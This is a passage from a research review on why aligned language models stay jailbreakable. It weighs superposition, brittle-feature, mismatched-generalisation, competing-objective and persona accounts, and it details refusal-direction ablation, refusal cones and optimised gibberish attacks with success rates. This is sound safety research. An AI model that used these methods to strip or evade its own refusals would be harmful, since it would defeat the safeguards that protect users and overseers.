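When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The researchers also varied which features tended to occur together in the training data. When the features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data tied all the classes together in a fixed pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Training data can therefore make attacks transfer by shaping how networks arrange their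 features, even if the features are sound predictors.

### Mixed evidence from image classifiers

Researchers cannot yet raise or lower superposition directly in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing a network's robustness changes its superposition. They took versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been through different amounts of adversarial training and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each, which breaks activations into many separately interpretable features, few of them active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer examined, strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures did, as one would expect if attacks work by combining many small overlaps.

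Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the final activation through a narrow layer. They then checked whether the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual side effects, leaving out the original and target classes.

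| Dimensions for the ten classes | Correlation | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

Overlap clearly shaped the attacks when the classifier had few dimensions, but the correlation does not measure how much of the vulnerability the overlap caused. Attacks also succeeded on the ten-dimensional classifier, where classes overlapped little. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Other weaknesses, such as the bugs Nakkiran found in individual networks, may matter more in some models.

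If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They used a sparse autoencoder to work out each feature's share p of the total activation, then calculated an effective number of features:

effective features = exp(−Σ p log p)

Four equally active features count as four, while one dominant feature and three weakly active ones count as little more than one. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

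On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it often lowered the number, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, some early layers lost up to half their features, while some deep layers ended up with four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while a network without it has to drop some of its existing features.

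This does not directly contradict the earlier ResNet18 result, which used a different measure and the harder ImageNet task, where a network has less spare capacity. But a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, so the total amount of superposition can't be what determines robustness.

### Could brittle features cause the superposition?

The third view may partly describe the first in terms of the network's internals. Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment with 30 strong features (labelled robust) and 70 weak ones (labelled non-robust). Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition.

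The design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's limit depended on the size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attacker could shift a single feature by about 1, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2. Also, the task was to reconstruct the input, so the features weren't used to predict a label.

Still, the result suggests another explanation for the experiments in which adversarial training reduced superposition. The networks may have become more robust because they dropped brittle features, with less superposition as a by-product. An experiment can support the third view only if it separates these two effects.

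### Evidence from language models

Language models seem to use superposition. By Bereska and colleagues' measure, one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, has up to 20 times as many effective features as neurons. But nobody appears to have repeated the main superposition experiments on refusal. One would change the amount of superposition in a chat model and measure how easily the model can be jailbroken. Another would derive a jailbreak from the overlaps between features and compare it with real attacks.

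The nearest thing to such an experiment is a defence tested in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026). It places a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a running chat model and replaces each activation with a reconstruction built from a few features, without changing the model's weights. Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-based search for meaningless text fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. The rate for a search that did not use gradients fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker optimised these attacks against the altered model or the original, which greatly affects how impressive the reduction is.

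Attacks also succeeded less often when fewer features were active. When Saiyed and colleagues let the autoencoder use about 310 features at a time in Gemma 2 9B, attacks made for unaltered models succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 0.9% when it used about 11.

These results fit the third view, because a reconstruction from a few features discards many of the small changes that an attack combines. However, the reconstruction has the same number of dimensions as the original activations, so the remaining features still overlap. Using fewer features also usually makes the reconstruction less accurate, and any large enough change to the activations might disrupt an attack tuned to the original ones. Adding random errors of the same size to the activations would be a useful control.

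Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) built a defence that shifts activations to counteract a jailbreak. In all four models they tested, it worked better when applied to the separate features of a sparse autoencoder than to the raw activations, especially against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Separating features evidently makes it easier to correct the right ones, but the result doesn't show that overlap between features made the attacks possible.

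*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found something closer to the example with three features. Under an attack that repeatedly reframes the request, safety features became less active only when other features suppressed them more strongly. Amplifying the suppressing features was enough to change whether the model refused. The finding does not establish whether the suppression was a side effect of how the model stores information, because a model can also learn to suppress one feature with another for good reasons, such as to avoid refusing a question about fiction.

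The 2024 workshop paper *Between the Bars* adds only weak evidence for this view. If attacks work through interference, they should activate features in combinations that ordinary text rarely produces. The paper's finding that gradient-based attacks lie far from normal inputs fits this prediction, but almost any account of meaningless text would predict the same. The paper also describes using its findings to make models more or less susceptible to jailbreaks without retraining. That suggests the attacks have some regular internal effect, but the effect need not come from superposition.

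### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) offer a mathematical theory of where the weakness arises, without relying on superposition. They treat a jailbreak as a smooth path from the lists of numbers that represent a harmful request to those that represent its jailbreak version, and ask which small steps along it make the model more likely to answer.

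At any point on the path, let g be the gradient of the signal that separates answering from refusing. Some directions of change also alter how harmful the model takes the request to be. Removing the part of g that lies along those directions leaves a refusal-escape direction:

escape direction = g − (part of g along the harm-changing directions)

Suppose g is (3, 4) and only the first number affects the harmful meaning. The escape direction is then (0, 4), and a step along it makes the model more likely to answer without changing how the model interprets the request. If refusal depended only on the harmful meaning, the escape direction would be zero.

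Chen and colleagues proved that the escape direction is exactly the sum of contributions from attention, the MLPs, the steps that rescale activations, the additions that combine each layer's output with its input, and a final "terminal" part. The terminal part is whatever influences whether the model answers or refuses at the end of the calculation but does not come from the harmful meaning.

The theory rests on two assumptions:

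- In some region around harmful requests, the model interprets their meaning correctly, and for small changes that interpretation depends only on a limited set of directions.
- The relevant functions are analytic throughout a larger connected region. An analytic function is so smooth that its values in any small area determine its values everywhere in the region.

The conflict between safety and usefulness follows from the second assumption. Removing every escape direction near harmful requests requires the attention and MLP modules to behave in one exact way there. Because the functions are analytic, that behaviour also determines how the modules behave on harmless requests in the larger region. If good answers to harmless requests need different behaviour, no single set of weights can satisfy both requirements.

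The conflict arises only if the two requirements differ, which Chen and colleagues do not prove for any actual model. It also concerns exact removal of escape directions, which is much stricter than a developer needs. The function 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) is analytic and never exactly zero, yet it is about 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = −1 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1. A model could in principle come similarly close to having no escape directions near harmful requests and behave quite differently elsewhere. Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much usefulness a developer would lose with this approximation, and they leave the question to future work.

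Their experiments covered five models and five kinds of attack, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. Along the paths, the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering, and the terminal part contributed most consistently. But they used a single direction, the gradient of the refusal signal at the original request, instead of measuring the harm-changing directions independently. A request of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 dimensions, so almost any change would lie mostly outside that one direction. They also did not compare the successful attacks with failed attacks or harmless rewording.

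The theory is also compatible with the first view. If changing an alarming word stops a refusal without altering the request's meaning, that change has a component along an escape direction. The decomposition describes which operations produce the effect, but the model may have learned to rely on the word because of its training data.

### What would separate this view from the first

On the third view, refusal could be vulnerable whether it relies on one direction or several, as long as other features overlap with them. If a jailbreak disturbs only the refusal signal, the model's recognition of harm might stay intact. If the overlap also affects the harm feature, that recognition might weaken. Attacks should transfer between models that arrange their features similarly. Robust training should help, but it may use up capacity the model needs for other things.

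These predictions are too flexible to decide between the views, so the best test is to change how the model stores information while keeping the training data the same. Researchers could train two copies of one base model on identical safety data, adding a penalty to one copy's training for overlap between the refusal signal and unrelated features. Stevinson and colleagues did something similar in their toy task. They kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

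If the copy with less overlap resisted jailbreaks better and still relied on the same cues in the request, that would be strong evidence for the third view. If the first view is right, the copy should be just as vulnerable to rewording, because the cues would still predict harm in the training data and an attacker could still remove them. Researchers would have to check that the penalty had not made the model drop its brittle features, as adversarial training did in Elimadi's experiment, or refuse more requests of every kind.

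The opposite test would keep the amount of overlap the same and change the data so that surface cues no longer predict harm. If the model then resisted attacks better, that would favour the first view. Liu and colleagues' remedies improved resistance and come close to this test, but nobody measured how the retraining affected the overlap between features. The results could also differ by type of attack, since interference may explain attacks that use strings of meaningless text better than those that use a persuasive story.

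## Fourth view: jailbreaks are a different kind of failure

Supporters of the fourth view attribute jailbreaks to how developers specify and train a chat model's behaviour, and they consider research on image classifiers a poor guide to jailbreaks. An image of a panda with altered pixels still shows a panda, so a classifier that labels it a gibbon has made a mistake. With a jailbreak, it can be less clear that the right response stayed the same or that the model misread the request.

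### When a story changes the right response

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss used in adversarial training in a form that covers any kind of change:

E[max over t in T of loss(f(t(x)), y)]

Here f is the model, x is the input, y is the correct response, and T is the set of changes to x that leave y the same. Tiny pixel changes clearly belong in T. Many jailbreaks are readable and add a role-play or a cover story, and people can disagree about whether such changes belong in T.

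Suppose someone asks how to open a locked front door. In this made-up example, helping a householder is worth 1 and helping a burglar costs 20. If p is the chance that the person is a householder, a model should answer when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 20

which requires p to be above about 95%. If 90% of the people who ask the bare question are householders, the model should refuse. If 97% of those who say they have locked themselves out are householders, it should answer them. But once burglars learn to say the same thing, p falls and the model should refuse again, although the words are identical. The correct label of a picture does not depend on who sends it.

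Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found signs of this problem when they varied how much the models o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. On tasks with a clear rule, such as sums where the attacker inserted a message to change the answer, attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases their success rate fell towards zero. More reasoning helped less when a program kept rewording harmful requests, because the program often found a version the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy. Even human graders often disagreed about such answers, so some of the jailbreaks researchers count may be disputes about what the policy allows.

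The argument does not cover content that a model should withhold whatever story accompanies the request. Rando and colleagues discuss the suggestion that jailbreaks are therefore easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chat model could withhold instructions for explosives in every case, while an image classifier must still output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole. They are doubtful, partly because an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own.

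### Safety training that covers less than the model can do

An image classifier learns its categories from the start, but a chat model learns to refuse only after it has learned to translate, write code and read unusual formats. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that safety training therefore covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle, which they called mismatched generalisation. When a request comes in a form that safety training did not cover, the model understands and answers it but does not apply what it learned about refusing.

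Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When they put the requests in a text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them, and only 3% of its replies gave the harmful answer. GPT-4 gave the harmful answer in 34% of its replies, because it was capable enough to read the encoding. They concluded that scaling up would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

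Later work supports the general idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of safeguards failing in languages that were rare in a model's training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that combining attack techniques produced support for the hypothesis. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety training on some kinds of unfinished text left models more vulnerable to most other kinds.

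*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that limited coverage may not be the only cause. In its experiments, one system learned to imitate a safe teacher and another an unsafe one, first in drone navigation and then in office tasks done by language models. The two systems had similar errors on the tasks used in training. Both had an error of 0.1 in drone navigation, and in the office tasks the error was 1.38 for the safe teacher and 1.00 for the unsafe one. But on new tasks, the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate. Safe behaviour may therefore be harder to extend to new cases even when a model has learned it well on familiar ones. These experiments involved carrying out tasks safely, however, and refusing a request may be simpler.

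Mismatched generalisation is hard to separate from the brittle-features view, because it explains where safety training fails and the brittle-features view explains what the model learned instead. One of Wei and colleagues' results fits both. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role-play, but it also refused a harmless request presented the same way. It seems to have learned to treat the role-play itself as a reason to refuse.

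### Aims that conflict

Wei and colleagues' other hypothesis was that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing goes against the first two aims.

They tested this by changing single details of an attack. GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests when they were unmodified. It answered 22% when told to begin with an agreeable opening, but only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when given rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. Because there were so few requests, 22% and 6% represent only seven answers and two. The agreeable opening also had no effect on Claude v1.3, and the GPT-4 results would be the same if safety training mainly changed the start of an answer.

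The conflict is visible in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, because of the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier predictions. In simplified form, the goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a refusal earns g more reward than a harmful answer, the model that does best on this formula has

odds of answering = (starting model's odds of answering) × e^(−g/β)

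Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer or refuse, and g/β is 7. The trained model then answers about 0.09% of the time. If an attacker finds wording that multiplies the starting model's odds of answering by 1,000, the trained model's odds also rise by a factor of 1,000, and it answers about 48% of the time. Better coverage of harmful requests would not remove the starting model's odds from the formula. A weaker penalty would reduce their influence, but would also let training disturb the model's other abilities. Real training does not reach this ideal solution, so the numbers only illustrate the conflict.

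In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that the conflict is between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers try to instil. His earlier *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) gives the example of withholding dangerous knowledge, which involves some dishonesty. No change to the training data would remove every conflict between these norms, so a developer has to decide which one takes priority and teach the model to apply that decision to requests designed to obscure it.

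### Answering as someone else

A base model can continue text by almost any kind of speaker. Later training teaches it to respond as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. If a jailbreak gets the model to respond as another character, the model may comply with requests that the assistant would refuse.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this shift inside three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average activation for each role. They then calculated a direction in activation space:

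Assistant Axis = (average activation as the normal assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the ends, the normal assistant was only 0.03 from one end. The base version of Gemma 2 had nearly the same main directions, so the model had probably learned the range of characters before its assistant training.

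Pushing activations towards the assistant end of the axis made persona-based jailbreaks less successful, and pushing them the other way made the models more likely to take on other identities. Lu and colleagues also tried a lighter correction that adjusts activations only when they leave their normal range along the axis. For example, if the lower limit were 5 and an activation was at 2, the correction would add 3. This reduced harmful behaviour without degrading the models' abilities. They concluded that training moves a model into the assistant's region but only weakly keeps it there.

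The experiment is good evidence that a model's persona affects its safety. It does not show that persona jailbreaks differ in kind from adversarial examples, because an attacker might push a model along this axis with brittle cues or interference between features. Models also drifted from the assistant persona in conversations with no attacker, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users. This drift has no obvious parallel in work on altered images.

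### Pfau's cognition and generalization attacks

In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau argues that "adversarial attack" and "jailbreak" are unhelpful categories and proposes two others. One is cognition attacks, which exploit a particular model's internal circuitry. A capable model has many generally useful circuits, and an attacker can find inputs that combine them in ways that go wrong. His examples include meaningless text found by automated search, encoded requests and direct changes to the model's activations.

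Generalization attacks exploit what training left unspecified. For example, someone might ask for dangerous help and say they will be killed without it. Training on ordinary questions and answers usually does not determine what the model should do in that case. The problem would remain even if nothing in the model's circuitry malfunctioned.

Pfau predicts that more ordinary data and exploration will steadily improve resistance to generalization attacks, but their effect on cognition attacks is less clear. He expects rewording or filtering inputs to help against many cognition attacks but not against generalization attacks. That seems right, since a paraphrase would destroy a string of meaningless text but preserve a threat to someone's life.

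Encoded requests are hard to classify. Pfau groups them with cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues use them as their main example of mismatched generalisation. If safety training never included encoded requests, mismatched generalisation seems the more accurate label, and more varied training data should help.

### Trick questions as training data

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) bears on Pfau's prediction. The researchers trained three open reasoning models on 72,000 "cunning" questions, most of them unrelated to safety. The questions came from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd puzzles, and each is misleading at first glance. In a similar puzzle, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible, but the car has to be there.

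During training, the model wrote its own answer to each question. A frozen copy of the model was given a hint about the trap and predicted each token of that answer. Training then moved the model's predictions towards the copy's. Some versions also had ordinary safety training on about 5,000 examples, none of them jailbreaks. Half were harmful requests to refuse, and half were sensitive but harmless requests to answer.

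The table shows how often attacks from one test set, WildJailbreak, produced an unsafe or controversial answer.

| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

On this test, the trick questions alone helped all three models more than safety training alone did. On another test, which also included undisguised harmful requests, safety training helped more. Adding the trick questions before safety training lowered the success rate for all three models on all three test sets, by 12.0 percentage points on average. Over-refusal rose by 0.8 to 2 points.

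Wang and colleagues had expected the puzzles to teach models to recognize disguised requests. To check, they had another model read the written reasoning. With the puzzles, the models correctly identified what the user wanted about as often as before. But the share of cases in which they also let a safety rule determine their response before any harmful planning rose by 14 to 16 percentage points. Since the models apparently already understood the disguised requests about equally well, the result fits the idea of competing aims better than the idea that disguises hide the request.

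The study supports Pfau's claim that broader data help against generalization attacks. It does not test the whole prediction, because Wang and colleagues did not vary the amount of data to see whether improvement was steady, or report separate results for meaningless text found by automated search. They also ran each experiment only once. They had no control model trained in the same way on 72,000 ordinary questions, so the training method may account for some of the gain. About 1% of the puzzles concerned safety, and they did not repeat the training without those puzzles. With a stronger safety-training method, the average benefit shrank to 2.4 points and two of the nine results got worse.

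Their theory of why the puzzles help also blurs the line between the views. It treats an activation h as the sum of a part that depends on meaning, z, and a part that depends on surface form, n:

h = Wz + Vn

A disguise that preserves the meaning changes only n, so it moves the activation by V times that change. Training on varied puzzles should make V smaller for the kinds of surface change the puzzles contain, but it may not for other kinds. This is close to the account of brittle surface cues, except that the training uses puzzles instead of reworded requests. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in their models.

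### Inner misalignment or a change of persona?

The essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws the larger conclusion stated in its title. Inner misalignment means a model has learned a different objective from the one its training was meant to teach. "Alignment by default" is the hope that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because their training text is full of them.

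The essay considers only plainly harmful requests. The text models are trained on makes clear that people would condemn helping with them, no one rewarded such help in training, and companies have strong reasons to prevent it. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is also a simple rule. The essay argues that if models still break it when a request is put in another tense or format, they must have learned narrow substitutes that work only on inputs like those in training.

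The essay's premise that new models keep being jailbroken within days has since become less true of the best-defended systems. For example, two systems withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, though this may be partly due to their filters. The essay also anticipates such progress, and points out that success after years of trial and error would not make alignment easy.

One commenter on the essay objects that a language model can simulate many characters, so it is not a single agent with a single set of aims. Some jailbreaks get a character with no scruples to answer in place of the assistant, which itself remains aligned. Others work because the assistant, though its values are sound, is gullible enough to believe a story that would justify helping if it were true.

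The essay's author replies that the safety of the whole model is what matters. On the persona account, alignment by default predicts that developers can easily give the assistant good values and can easily make it the only character who answers. The author considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agrees about the second and cites Lu and colleagues' work as progress toward it. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how many jailbreaks work by making the model accept something false, and neither offers data on that.

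The commenter also says that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective. If so, even a readable story may work partly because of its exact wording. A person deceived by the story would presumably also be deceived by a paraphrase, so this sensitivity to wording is evidence for brittle features.

### Do the two differ only in degree?

A critic can accept all these observations and still deny that jailbreaks are a separate kind of failure. In Zaremba and colleagues' formula, T can contain pixel changes, encodings or cover stories, as long as the right response stays the same. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are then both worst-case shifts away from the training data, and jailbreaks only involve a larger and less well-defined set of changes. Hendrycks and Gilmer's broad account of superficial correlations would include both.

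The essay dismisses the idea that jailbreaks are merely a robustness failure, because models seem to know the rule they break. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes learning the wrong goal from correct feedback as a subset of robustness failures. So showing that a model learned the wrong goal does not rule out a robustness failure.

Similar defences also help against both jailbreaks and manipulated images. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence against each. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced errors on manipulated images and on text tasks with clear rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a shared explanation, that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. In its experiments, even the less robust models benefited from reasoning when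 the attacker could make only smaller changes.

But the formula works only when people agree on y, and with some cover stories they don't. It also describes the result of a failure, not the cause. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes an agent that loses its abilities in a new situation from one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal, and cites adversarial examples as a case where the two are hard to tell apart. A classifier produces only a label, so a wrong label could come from either problem. A jailbroken model that gives a detailed, relevant answer has evidently interpreted the request correctly, though this doesn't prove it detected the harm.

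Some failures of chat models also depend on the model having a reasoning process to attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that extra reasoning can make smaller open models more robust. But when attackers had access to the reasoning, extra reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

The critic is right that one definition can cover many jailbreaks and adversarial examples, but the two may still have different causes, and the cause determines which remedy will work. Training on more varied examples can help a model apply a rule to unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot settle what the rule should be when a story in the prompt makes the right response unclear.

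### Which jailbreaks the view explains

The fourth view best explains role-play, persuasion and instructions that make refusing awkward. These attacks give the model an apparent reason to answer, which a person can usually identify. If the view is right, they should work on many models with similar aims, whatever their internal design. Role-play and conflicting instructions could leave the model's recognition of harm intact, while a convincing cover story might weaken it. The view is compatible with refusal depending on one internal direction or on several.

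Jailbreaks that use encodings or rare languages fit the idea of mismatched generalisation, but putting a harmful request in one of these forms clearly doesn't change the right response, so the brittle-features view explains them equally well. On either view, training on more forms of input should help.

This view is weakest at explaining why meaningless text found by automated search works, since such text contains no story or other reason for the model to answer. Competing objectives could partly explain the effect if the text makes an agreeable opening more likely, but they couldn't explain why one string does this and a similar one doesn't. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both of Wei and colleagues' causes and adds separate categories for adversarial robustness and mixed attacks.

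## Is refusal controlled by a single internal direction?

Each of the four views could be true whether one direction in a model's activations controls refusal or several do. Even so, researchers often treat a single controlling direction as evidence that refusals are brittle, because it looks like a fragile feature and an attacker would need to change only that direction. Several independent directions would look more like separate safeguards.

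Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a single internal direction that controls refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and concluded that their findings underscore "the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". Later studies have found more than one direction. It is also unclear whether a result about a model's internals gives much evidence of how rewording a prompt affects its refusals.

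### Removing and adding a direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded its activations at the end of each request. They then subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then the difference d is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing d by 5 gives d̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

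The amount of d̂ in an activation x is the reading d̂ · x, calculated as in the example with three features. The removal test takes that amount out of the activation:

x′ = x − (d̂ · x) d̂

If a harmful request has the activation (5, 5), the reading d̂ · x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along d̂ but keeps whatever the model stored in the perpendicular direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this removes one dimension and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction.

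The addition test adds d to the activations on a harmless request. In the example, this moves (1, 1) to (4, 5), the average for harmful requests. If the model then refuses, the direction is enough to cause a refusal.

### What Arditi and colleagues found

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, it used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a direction for each combination of layer and position just after the request. It used another 32 requests of each type to choose the direction that worked best, then tested that direction on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless requests. It counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and used a guard model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

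Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer harmful requests and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse.

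These results show that each model has a direction that passes both tests. Each model may have others, since the search kept only the best candidate. Arditi and colleagues call their study an existence proof, and add that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. It could represent harm, danger or something harder to name.

One result also suggests that refusal has another source. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in one test, but to only 22.6% when its default safety instructions came before the request. Qwen 7B showed no such drop with its own default instructions, which are minimal. The explicit safety wording may not fully explain this difference, since further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the model families also respond differently to such instructions.

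In 2026 an independent replication posted on an online forum confirmed the main result for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction stopped refusals on at least 97 of 100 harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals on 99 of 100 harmless ones. The author then gave each layer its own direction and removed all of them except the one in the layer that had originally worked best. This stopped refusals just as well, so the author concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

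The result has a simpler explanation. Layers leave earlier contributions in place, so a signal written by one layer remains available to later layers. Removing the signal from those later layers would block it even if only one layer had produced it. The experiment shows that the signal can be intercepted at many layers, but those layers may not be producing it independently.

### Cones of directions

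Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of calculating them from averages. They looked for directions whose removal would make the model answer harmful requests but leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and whose addition would make it refuse harmless requests. Removing the directions they found suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference between averages, and did less damage, with a 40% smaller loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA on average.

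They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. The regions have the shape of a cone:

direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

The b's are perpendicular directions that form the edges of the cone. Their amounts cannot be negative, since that would push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that they worked. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen models, more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models.

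A cone could still belong to a single mechanism. Two directions can be perpendicular in one layer and yet affect each other later, because each layer's calculations can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen: removing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions a and b meet it if, at every layer,

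similarity(x, a) = similarity(x after removing b, a)

and the same holds with a and b exchanged. The similarity here is the cosine, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. Each additional direction was less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference between averages. Removing several differences between averages, taken from different layers, gave no similar improvement. The independent directions therefore seem to contribute to refusal in different ways.

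This evidence is weakened by the fact that a gradient search finds any direction that produces the desired answers, including ones the model seldom uses. To check whether input text could affect one of their independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for meaningless text that weakened it. The text they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But they searched specifically for text that would weaken that direction, so we still don't know whether ordinary attacks affect it. The searches for directions also all used the same target answers, which the researchers had produced with the help of the original direction.

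### Why one direction and several can both pass

In a made-up example, a model adds up three separate signals and refuses when the total is above 10. On a harmful request the signals are 5, 4 and 3, so the total is 12 and the model refuses. Removing any one signal lowers the total to 7, 8 or 9, and the model answers. Raising any one signal by 11 on a harmless request makes the model refuse. Each signal passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, although none controls refusal alone.

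So the removal and addition tests can't distinguish a single mechanism from several that add up. They can better show whether the signals back each other up, because if each could cause a refusal alone, removing one would change nothing. In the 13 models, removing one direction was usually enough to stop refusals, so any other directions do not work as full backups.

Each independent direction in Gemma 2 2B was only partly effective on its own, which suggests that the remaining signals were still enough to cause refusal on many requests. Refusal would then have some redundancy, though less than the phrase "multiple independent mechanisms" might imply.

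### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or based on the assumption that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

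Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The researchers chose test requests so that the model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. After they added a direction, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. They concluded that the directions act as a single control, and that the choice of direction mostly affects how the refusal is worded. For example, a direction derived from requests that treat the model as human made it mention being an AI when it refused, while one derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

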